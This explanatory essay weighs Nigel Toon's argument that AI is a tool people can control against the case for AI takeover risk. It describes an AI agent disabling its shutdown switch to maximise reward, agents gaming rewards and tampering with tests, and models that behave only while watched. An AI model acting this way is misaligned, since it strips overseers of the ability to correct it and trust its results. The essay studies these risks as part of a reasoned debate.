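# Nigel Toon on existential risk from AI

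## Who Nigel Toon is and which warnings he was answering

Nigel Toon is a British technology executive who co-founded the AI chip company Graphcore and was its chief executive for many years. He also wrote *How AI Thinks* (2024), a book for general readers in which he argues that AI is a tool that people can keep under control. He thinks the danger comes from what people and companies do with AI, and that an AI takeover, which prominent researchers began to warn about loudly in 2023, is unlikely.

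Toon's background is in semiconductors rather than AI research. He spent 13 years at the American chip maker Altera, where he built the European business, and later co-founded Icera, which made modem chips for 3G phones. The UK government gave this career history in *Business Secretary appoints 6 new non-executive directors*, when it named him in September 2021 to the board of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public research money. By then he was running Graphcore. Toon recalled in *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (2026) that he and the engineer Simon Knowles began work on the idea over a pub lunch in Bath in January 2012 and founded the company in July 2016.

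The arithmetic of machine learning consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Graphcore's processors do this on more than a thousand small cores at once. They hold as much memory as possible on the chip, so data travels a shorter distance and the chip uses less energy.

A funding round in 2020 valued the company at $2.8 billion, according to UKTN, a British technology news outlet. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it had sales of only $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million in 2022, and that in October 2023, the month before the government's AI safety summit, it disclosed that it needed new capital within months. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought the company in summer 2024. Toon (2024) announced the sale on 11 July in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute* but did not give a price. Bloomberg's sources put the price at about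 $600 million, and people who spoke to Sifted for *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) said it was less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in.

Toon stepped down as executive chair on 31 July 2026. By then he had co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm that will back chip and AI companies. In his departure statement he wrote about chips, staff and British economic growth but did not mention AI risk.

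Toon's commercial interests bear on how to read him. In his *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute* (2023), dated 31 March, he asked Rishi Sunak to direct a large share of a £900 million public computing budget to British suppliers, and offered up to 3,000 of Graphcore's own processors for the project. He also complained that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was shutting out competitors by supplying researchers cheaply. Fortune (2023) reported that in October he was still calling the government's planned spending inadequate. Someone in his position gains when governments and companies buy more AI hardware, and probably loses if regulators slow the largest training projects. He also has a business reason to distrust the biggest technology firms. These interests don't refute his arguments, nor do commercial interests reliably predict someone's view of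 AI risk, since several of the people who signed the gravest warnings of 2023 were running AI companies themselves.

### The ideas behind the warnings

An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves would also count.

Most of the worry about existential risk from AI concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the term, but the central argument is older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and human intelligence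 would be "left far behind". Good called this rapid rise in ability an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, starts his history of the field's worries about catastrophe from passages like this one and acknowledges that the early versions were pure speculation. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. He was wrong about the timing, but his argument does not depend on it.

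Toon addressed this argument directly in his eleventh chapter, "An Ultra-Intelligent Machine", and his twelfth, "Is a Singularity Event Possible?" He uses "singularity" to mean the point at which an AI that can reprogram itself sets off an intelligence explosion and perhaps makes humans obsolete. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term in a 1993 essay. Vinge had also already rejected the word Toon relies on most, "tool". He wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that a machine of the kind Good described "would not be humankind's 'tool'", any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

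An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power, against human wishes. The usual account of how this could happen, which Burden traces to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom, is that certain intermediate steps help a capable system reach almost any goal. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it could not finish its task, and a reason to acquire computing power and raw materials, because they would help. Bostrom's example is a system told to maximise the production of paperclips, which turns the planet into a factory and blocks the people who try to stop it. The example is deliberately silly, and is meant to show that the danger does not depend on malice or consciousness. It assumes a system that pursues one goal single-mindedly, which people do not do and future AI systems may not do either.

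An AI takeover would be one route to an existential catastrophe, and deliberate human misuse, such as someone engineering a pandemic with AI's help, might be another. Someone could therefore reject every takeover scenario and still have an existential risk to deal with.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months newspapers were covering concerns about AI that had mostly stayed among specialists. The first of the big public warnings in 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories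 did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules and let outsiders audit them. The signatories did not want AI research in general to stop.

In a single paragraph, the signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether companies should automate all the jobs, and whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Toon shares many of these concerns, especially about misinformation and corporate power, but he disagrees with the signatories about nonhuman minds.

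The second warning left out the near-term complaints. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It carried weight because the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no reasons, and the signatories did not have to agree on how extinction might happen or how likely it was. It is therefore good evidence that eminent people took the risk seriously, but no evidence about how AI might cause extinction. In Britain, UKTN's *AI extinction warning* found some people in the field who fully agreed and others who thought the risk overblown.

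Two of the signatories, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, were among Graphcore's early backers, according to Toon's speaker biography, Rise of AI's *Dr. Nigel Toon*.

The British government then brought the parties together at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Graphcore among the confirmed participants, and Toon had announced that he would attend. On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries recognised in it both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and the need to work together on the most advanced systems.

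The organisers held separate roundtables on misuse and loss of control, and the chairs' notes, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are more informative than the declaration. Participants in the misuse roundtable concluded that models of GPT-4's class already made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow. Those in the loss of control roundtable judged that current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could do little in the physical world. They expected future models to improve in all three respects.

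The participants at that table thought that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. They also found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future system, "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", could pose an existential threat. Toon could accept most of this position, which is much more cautious than the extinction statement, but he could not easily accept the refusal to rule the danger out. The participants also named misuse as a possible cause of existential catastrophe, whereas Toon tends to present it as the thing to worry about instead.

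### The book and its readers

Toon wrote *How AI Thinks* during 2022 and 2023, before and during these events. Torva, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it on 8 February 2024, and he promoted it at festivals for most of that year, as Clarke reported in *Graphcore’s CEO Nigel Toon authors AI book, goes on the road*. In the introduction, he says that friends, doctors, politicians, a prime minister and members of the royal family had told him that they did not understand AI and that it scared them. Toon wrote that "our lack of understanding leads us to fear the machine," and he wanted to give such people enough knowledge to lose that fear.

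He traces part of the fear to the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. He recalls that children at early test screenings of *Shrek* cried at a Princess Fiona who was too lifelike. Films about sentient machines that seize power play on the same reaction. He hopes that readers who learn how AI works will come to see it as a tool "following a method imprinted by humans".

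This may well be right about what troubles the general public, but it does not explain the warnings of 2023. Hinton and Bengio knew neural networks well, so unfamiliarity was not why they signed the extinction statement. Toon names Hinton among the leading figures he has met. To show that the two are wrong, he needs to answer their arguments.

He does offer one, but it is a small part of the book. The two chapters on the ultra-intelligent machine and the singularity take up about 19 of some 320 pages, compared with 44 for the chapters on AI's present challenges and on responsible AI. His wording in the introduction also varies in strength. He writes at one point that AI "is not going to run out of control", and at another that it is a tool that "can be kept firmly under human control". The second claim is far easier to defend, because it leaves the outcome to people instead of predicting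 it.

Press reviews of *How AI Thinks* were friendly. Penguin's page for the book quotes John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, who called it "sparky" and a "well-grounded introduction" to how AI evolved and how it may, "we hope", be controlled, and Simon Hunt of the *Evening Standard*, who found it accessible and timely. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so they reveal little about any weaknesses the reviewers saw. Flaherty, in *How AI Thinks brings AI to the people*, for the electronics trade outlet eeNews Europe, praised a "sensible, easy read" but found that it lacked depth in places and left out key research on bias. He did not discuss AI takeover, but members of the public did in reviews on Goodreads' page for *How AI Thinks*, and they were divided. One was relieved to read that a *Terminator*-style revolt is mostly fiction but was not sure that Toon had "convincingly made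 the case". Another called the tone "breezily reassuring" and thought that reassurance from someone so influential in the industry might have the opposite effect.

### What the record consists of

There are only a few sources for Toon's views on existential risk, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. The book is the best of them because he sets out his reasoning at length and in his own words, but he based that reasoning on the systems of 2022 and 2023. The next best is his article *AI Safety Summit*, which he published under his own name on Graphcore's website on 23 October 2023. It is equally reliable for his wording, but it is short and mainly about regulation.

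He also gave podcast interviews, including UKTN's *Getting AI safety right* (2023), released just before the summit. A recording is good evidence of what a speaker said, though people often speak loosely. UKTN's written summary is weaker evidence because all but a phrase or two is in the outlet's words. A magazine interview falls between the two because it quotes him directly, but an editor chose the quotations.

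Readers' summaries are the weakest source, though some are useful. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in August 2024 that Toon considers a superintelligence explosion "unlikely" and thinks the risk comes from human misuse. That fits the book's general position, but "unlikely" is the reviewer's word, and it is milder than Toon's own statement that AI is not going to run out of control.

His announcements of the sale in 2024 and of his departure in 2026 can be firmly attributed to him, but they concern business, and neither is evidence of whether he still holds the views in the book.

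## Why Toon doubts that AI will take over, and the case against him

Toon makes his case against an AI takeover in scattered remarks rather than as a single argument. This account of his two chapters on the ultra-intelligent machine and the singularity relies on Goodreads reviews, which give his conclusions but little of his reasoning.

### Do the people who fear a takeover understand AI?

In the introduction, Toon writes that "supposed experts" are coming forward with strong opinions about the disruption AI may bring. He adds that AI is complex, and that people who don't understand a powerful new tool can easily take it for a threat to humanity. The ignorance he describes is the general public's. He names nobody in the passage, and he does not go as far as saying that the famous people who warn of catastrophe don't know how AI works.

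The stronger claim would be wrong. Toon opens his first chapter with ChatGPT, which is a neural network, and Geoffrey Hinton backed neural networks when few others did. In a June 2025 interview, transcribed in full in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton recalled that not many people had believed such networks could work, and that a rival school wanted to base AI on logic. He also distinguished misuse from takeover. According to the summary of the same interview in Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he treated cyberattacks, bioweapons and election manipulation by bad actors as one danger, and a superintelligence that escapes human control as another.

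Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, gave a technical reason for similar fears in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training rewards systems for what people can measure, which often differs from what they want. It may also favour systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain it.

Expertise of this kind doesn't make a warning right. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, whom Toon has also met, have publicly dismissed fears of extinction. An expert in training networks may still have little idea what a far more capable one would do, since nobody has observed one. But because people who understand the technology this well disagree, Toon has to rely on his other reasons.

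### Purposes that come from people

Toon's most important reason is that he sees AI as a tool. In the introduction he writes that AI, like any machine, "has limitations in what it can do and is under our control". He made the point more carefully in his article before the Bletchley summit, writing that AI may sometimes appear to have human attributes, but that these are outcomes of a method people developed, and we should not "attribute human behaviour to or blame the machine". He still held this view in late 2024, when Fergus Byrne interviewed him for Marshwood Vale Magazine and paraphrased him as saying that people still run AI and that it is a long way from replicating consciousness or the human brain. One reader on Goodreads came away reassured that AI "will always be based on human purpose".

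Toon is right to warn against inferring a mind from fluent text. He recounts the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was acting in a sentient way and compared it to a seven- or eight-year-old. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any.

The argument for takeover risk doesn't require AI to be conscious, though. Toon mentions Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue presumably won without feeling anything. In this debate, a system's "goal" is just the outcome that its actions reliably push towards. The worry is that this outcome may differ from the one its makers intended.

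Toon's own description of machine learning gives some reason to think that it could. He explains that programmers tell a conventional computer what to do at every step, whereas they give an AI system a method and let it learn from information. So people don't write what the system learns. He gives the example of an experimental chatbot from Meta which, the BBC reported, answered a question about Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, by saying that his company exploits people for money. Presumably nobody at Meta intended it to say that.

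Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this gap. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, and so understand the training process much better than its product. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. The slight difference between what evolution selected for and what people pursue became visible only once they were capable enough to act on it.

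A Goodreads reviewer in July 2025 finished Toon's book with a related fear, that AI modelled on the human brain might rewrite its own code to avoid being shut down. The reviewer assumed that AI would have to inherit a survival instinct from biology to do this, but a simple example shows that it would not.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, to close customer complaints, and rewards it for each one closed. The agent can close 10 an hour, or 100 in a ten-hour day. There is an even chance that staff will switch it off halfway through the day, when it has closed 50. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it will close 75 on average. If it spends the first hour disabling the switch, it will close 90. An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected count will therefore disable the switch, and would do so at any chance of a shutdown above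 one in five. It would also favour plans that bring it more computing power, since it could then close complaints faster. The agent doesn't need to fear death to act this way. It also doesn't consider whether customers are satisfied, because the company rewarded it for closing complaints, not for solving them.

This example assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can reach it, and gives weight only to the count. Its designers could put the switch out of reach or penalise tampering. Today's language models, which learn from human writing and many kinds of feedback, also don't obviously maximise any single number. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such barriers would fail against a superintelligence. According to a review of their book by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh, they answer the objection that an AI is stuck inside a computer by citing experiments that found AI systems surprisingly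 good at persuading or bribing people to act for them.

There is evidence for the less dramatic half of the argument. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored higher on average than human players. Language models that write code have since done something similar by tampering with the tests meant to check their work.

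An agent that cheats appears to succeed, but by a method that the person who set the task would reject. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a boat that went round in circles, so the case counts against the idea that an AI system's purposes are simply the ones people give it. It does not show a drive for power, however. An agent that farms points or fakes a result has found a shortcut through its task. Seeking power would mean gathering access or resources beyond what the task needs, or resisting people who tried to stop it, and the boat did neither.

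Such cases also give Toon some support, since developers can change the reward, but only if they notice the problem. If an agent cheated on one task in a thousand, it would cheat about 1,000 times over a million tasks, and its developers would have to find those cases among 999,000 honest ones.

Toon could correctly answer that people are still responsible for all of this. He wants regulators to control the developers and the organisations that use AI, and he wrote in 2023 that regulation "cannot rely on the AI controlling itself". But being responsible for something doesn't mean being able to control it. Engineers are responsible if a dam they built bursts, but that doesn't stop it from bursting. Toon's argument identifies whom to hold to account after an AI takeover, if anyone still could, but it gives no reason to think a takeover won't happen.

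Yudkowsky and Soares overreach in the other direction. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Soares what the book's title meant, Soares began by restating it, with "it" standing for artificial superintelligence. A sympathetic reviewer on the forum LessWrong explained in *Book Review* that the claim is about superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. Even this reviewer wanted to put "probably" before "dies". A cooler assessment in the national security outlet Lawfare found the thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard alignment is (making an AI pursue what its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

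These gaps seem real, and they are good reasons to reject near-certainty of doom. But they don't support Toon's claim, made at one point, that AI is not going to run out of control. To support that claim, he would need favourable answers to at least some of the same questions.

### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Toon's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion are the hardest to find. In his introduction he raises the question and says only that there are "good reasons to be optimistic about the future". The Goodreads reviewer who reported that he considers one unlikely mentioned "various reasons" but listed none. Another reviewer, writing in Romanian in May 2026, called him sceptical of even a distant singularity and linked this to his view that AI is a complex instrument without consciousness, whose inputs and outputs people can control. If that is his main reason, it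 is a weak one, because a system can be good at designing AI without being conscious, just as Deep Blue was good at chess.

A second possible reason is the size of the brain. Toon puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 1.7 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, and calls this small next to the 100 trillion or so connections in a human brain. He doesn't use the comparison to argue against an intelligence explosion, and it would be weak evidence against one. By his figures, GPT-4 has less than 2% as many parameters as the brain has connections, yet he reports a few pages earlier that it scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam.

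Scepticism about the singularity has a respectable history. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when God is supposed to carry the faithful up to heaven. Burden considers this scepticism reasonable, since the early speculations had no formal framework or observations to support them.

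The philosopher David Thorstad has since developed the sceptical case in much more detail than Toon. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* starts from the assumption behind an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An explosion depends on this remaining true over many rounds of improvement.

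For example, if an AI system starts with an ability of 100 and each generation designs a successor that is 10% better, ability reaches about 11,700 after 50 generations. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the first redesign adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, ability never passes 120, and there is no explosion even though the system keeps improving itself. Thorstad expects diminishing returns, partly because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and partly because a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest one. An AI that designs new chips in an afternoon still has to wait for a factory to make them.

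His evidence includes the history of computer hardware. The most advanced chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

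This is a serious argument, but "linear" depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and the odds are what matter in a contest between people and machines. Hardware is also only one route to better AI. An AI system that finds a more efficient training method gets more out of existing chips.

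Thorstad, too, argues against an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which AI systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the recent philosophical criticism and concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It concludes that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do, by enough to matter for safety. That claim seems more important than the extreme one, because people could lose control of a system that was only moderately better than them at research, persuasion and hacking.

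Toon himself does not expect AI to stall. In an interview with Gazettabyte after SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024, he said that "one-dimensional scaling" was over but that models would still get bigger and much more complex. He described systems that combine many specialised models and review their own reasoning before they answer, and he thought they would need ever more computing power. A chip maker would be expected to say this, though he was right about the importance of reasoning models. His view could also support the case for slower progress, since an AI that needs more hardware for each advance can't improve itself overnight. Toon didn't draw that conclusion or discuss takeover in the interview.

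By 2026 people were arguing about whether an intelligence explosion had already begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI could not yet learn as it went or make itself smarter. Their objection fits Toon's picture of a machine that reprograms itself. But an intelligence explosion would only require a company's AI systems to do most of the research that produces the next model. No single system would have to rewrite its own code, and people could still sign off on the results.

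The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described such a process step by step in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). An imaginary American company uses its AI agents first to write code and then to do more and more of its research, and each generation of models helps to build the next. The models go from writing code better than people to superintelligence in about a year. The scenario shows how the steps could follow from one another, but it isn't evidence that they will. It also assumes that improvements keep coming rapidly, which Thorstad doubts.

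Even AI that could replace the best human researchers might not cause an intelligence explosion, because Thorstad's bottlenecks would remain. Toon's doubts about a sudden, unlimited explosion therefore seem reasonable. His case is weaker if he meant that AI will not greatly accelerate its own development, since progress could be very fast for several years before bottlenecks stopped it.

### Wolves, steam engines and adaptation

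Toon also appeals to history. People have made tools for millions of years, he writes, and their attitude to them has often gone from fear to acceptance, "followed by dependence". He places AI in a line of tools that includes flint blades, ox-drawn ploughs and steam engines. Part 1 opens with a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams that people regard anything invented after they turn 35 as unnatural. A critical Goodreads reviewer says Toon also compares AI with the domestication of wolves, and complains that such analogies make concern about AI look like modern Luddism.

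Comparisons like these can show that fear is a poor guide to danger, but not that every new technology is safe. The sample is also biased, because nobody would be here to write about a technology that had killed everyone. And unlike a plough or the other tools on Toon's list, AI may be able to make plans, so it could respond to people's attempts to restrain it.

The wolves are a better comparison, since wolves do act for themselves, but how reassuring it is depends on why domestication worked. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) distinguishes breeding from blind evolution, and argues that AI systems can evolve without turning selfish or harmful. It says the outcome depends on which traits the process favours and who decides which systems get copied. Just as dog breeders decided which animals had puppies, AI companies decide which models to develop and which to drop, and as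 long as they do, they can select for obedience. This is a more careful version of Toon's point, and a fairly good one.

Christiano's worry applies here too. If developers select the models that score best, they may get models that are merely good at scoring well. A breeder who can't tell a tame animal from one that behaves only while watched has less control than it appears. Wolves were also never cleverer than the people who tamed them. Leigh reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use the same animals to make the opposite point, that humans keep dogs as pets but not wolves. The British, for example, exterminated their wolves centuries ago. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a superintelligence takes people's place and decides which creatures are worth keeping.

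People may also have less time to adapt to AI than they had to adapt to steam power. Customers were buying James Watt's steam engines by 1776, but Britain did not appoint its first factory inspectors until 1833. People adapted, but it took 57 years, and workers suffered considerably in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, 57 years of progress would take less than three.

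The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a jump of five years' progress in one year could skip the minor failures that would otherwise have prompted regulation or better safety work. With cars and guns, he points out, people had weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. Toon raised a similar concern in October 2023, when he warned that countries and companies afraid of falling behind might push ahead so fast that problems would only come to light later.

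## The dangers Toon puts first, and what he would do about them

Toon's warning about pushing ahead too fast comes from the last paragraph of his article for the Bletchley summit, which he subtitled "First Do No Harm". Just before it, he uses "existential risk" in an unusual sense, writing that the "biggest existential risk" for companies and countries may be that rivals overtake them in AI, because they could miss bigger gains than any technology has yet brought.

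Business people often talk this way. A camera maker that ignored digital photography faced an existential risk of this kind, but if it went bankrupt, its customers could buy cameras from someone else. A country that adopts AI late may become poorer, but it can still catch up, whereas humanity can't recover from extinction. A company that fears falling behind will speed up, while people who fear an AI takeover mostly want the leading companies to slow down. Toon doesn't discuss extinction in the article, so the sentence isn't evidence of how likely he thinks it is.

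Toon then concedes that harms may only be discovered later, which is more useful to his opponents. Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth £100 million. If both spend six months testing their systems, they earn £50 million each. If only one skips the tests, it takes £80 million of the market but loses £10 million on average to faults that testing would have caught, and its rival earns £20 million. If both skip them, each ends up with £40 million. Each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and finish £10 million worse off than if both had tested.

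People who fear a loss of control make much the same argument about racing, so Toon grants them one of their premises. He doesn't grant the other two they need, which are that one of the hidden problems could be an AI system that pursues something its makers didn't intend, and that people could no longer correct it once they noticed. The "negative issues" he had in mind could just as well be biased hiring software or leaked medical records, which people can still fix after some harm. But his concession weakens the comfort he takes from history, since people can't adapt to a harm that competition keeps hidden.

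### Deepfakes and false information

The harms Toon himself names are closer to daily life. In an interview for the September 2024 issue of Marshwood Vale Magazine, he picked out deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Byrne, in *Who Knows What You Are Thinking*, paraphrases him as saying that they are among the "obvious things" that should be illegal. Toon also wanted rules for messaging apps to stop the spread of misinformation (false information shared by mistake) and disinformation (false information shared to deceive).

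British law has moved some way towards Toon's position on deepfakes, mainly sexual ones. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, says that a 2025 Act made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Only magistrates' courts can try the offence, whereas in South Korea creating a sexual deepfake can bring seven years in prison. In August 2026 Scotland and Northern Ireland were still preparing offences of their own. The law also covers people who make or supply "nudification" tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on those offences in October.

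These laws are hard to enforce. According to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), investigations into images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, show that anonymity, platform data and national borders can hinder prosecutions. The communications regulator Ofcom has therefore also put pressure on the platforms, warning them in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images (Ofcom, 2026).

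The case for banning political deepfakes turned out to be less obvious than Toon suggested. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported on 1 December that the government had turned down a ban because there is no reliable way to tell when someone has made content with AI. That difficulty is real but not decisive, since Parliament outlawed sexual deepfakes even though investigators also struggle to trace them. A better reason for caution might be that a ban could catch satire.

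One clear example of the harm comes from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, when a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the vote was off. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Vijay Rangarajan, who runs Britain's Electoral Commission, thinks a similar video would "move a significant amount of votes" in a British election. Connolly won, but that doesn't show he is wrong, since nobody knows how many votes she lost. The Commission's planned system would alert candidates to a significant deepfake within three hours. That would help a week before polling day, but it would be too late for a video posted two hours before the polls close.

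### Who should read the messages

Toon thought messaging apps were a harder problem. Many of them use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. To stop harmful messages, someone would have to examine everyone's messages and decide which were harmful. Toon relayed the app owners' argument that doing so would break their customers' trust, then asked, "do we want Elon Musk to be the person making that decision?" He suggested "you and your representatives in government" instead.

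He left it as a question, though his wording favours the representatives. His own comparison with China shows why choosing them isn't safe either. He told Byrne that Chinese leaders would defend their tight control of the internet as keeping everybody safe, and that the trouble starts "when you become a person of interest" for saying something against the state. He attributed the difference to Confucian and Christian values. That explanation is too simple, because elected governments also have reasons to read their critics' messages.

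There is also a practical problem, whoever decides, because even accurate scanning software can flag far more innocent messages than illegal ones. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and the software catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent message in 1,000. It will flag 990 illegal messages and about a million innocent ones. For each illegal message it catches, someone will have to read about 1,000 innocent private ones.

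UK law doesn't give anyone the power to scan private messages for misinformation. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) describes the closest power, a "technology notice" that orders a company to use approved detection software, but only against terrorism and child sexual abuse. Ofcom can't issue such a notice until the software has met official accuracy standards. The standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced an approved tool, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

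Some campaigners want "client-side scanning", which checks a message on the user's own phone before the app encrypts it. Ofcom said in November that it can't require this because it has no power to regulate devices. In the same rules, which still need Parliament's approval, it told large platforms to look for child abuse images only in content that users share publicly. It also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect abuse images. If software can't yet be trusted to recognise fraud, it is even less likely to tell a false political claim from a true one.

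Ministers want to go further than Ofcom can. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out plans for a law that would make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. Phones would block such images by default, including in other companies' apps, until users proved they were adults. Elected politicians would choose what to block, but software from companies such as Apple and Google would presumably classify each picture. Musk's social network X already works under a similar arrangement. As Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) explains, X decides what to do about suspected hate and terror content that users report, and now has to account for those decisions every quarter. In practice, then, the answer to Toon's question is often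 both the state and the companies.

A third possibility is that nobody reads the messages. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that weakening encryption breaches European human rights law, which would limit even an elected government. The group campaigns for free expression, so it is not neutral on this. It also reports that WhatsApp would leave Britain, which has about 2% of its users, rather than comply with a technology notice.

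That threat supports the concern about foreign companies' power. Byrne, not Toon, writes in the interview that businesses based abroad have enormous power over people's data and that "we are already controlled by a foreign power". A company willing to lose 2% of its customers has a strong bargaining position against a government whose voters use its app every day. Yet WhatsApp would be using that power to keep the state out of private messages. Loss of privacy and unchecked corporate power are both on Toon's list of dangers, but reducing one can therefore make the other worse, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

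Rangarajan raised the more worrying possibility that the platforms themselves might be involved in election interference. Ball reports that the Electoral Commission had found signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election, which would probably require a social media company's involvement. If that is confirmed, it would be strong evidence for Toon's view that the owners of these systems need watching.

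### Oaths, institutes and warnings

Toon's remedies are mostly institutional. In the summit article he proposed that AI developers adopt a professional rule modelled on doctors' Hippocratic oath, "first do no harm". Global standards would make it mandatory, universities would teach it, and developers who upheld it would win awards. He expected experts to report wrongdoing by their peers, and thought this culture would be easier to build quickly than common global regulations.

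The oath seems the weakest of his ideas. A doctor who harms patients can lose the licence to practise, but AI developers don't need a licence. And in the race between the two companies above, a developer who insisted on testing would cost their employer £20 million whether or not the rival was testing too. A few people will refuse anyway, and their reports may be valuable, but that is a lot to ask of individuals when all the companies' incentives work against it.

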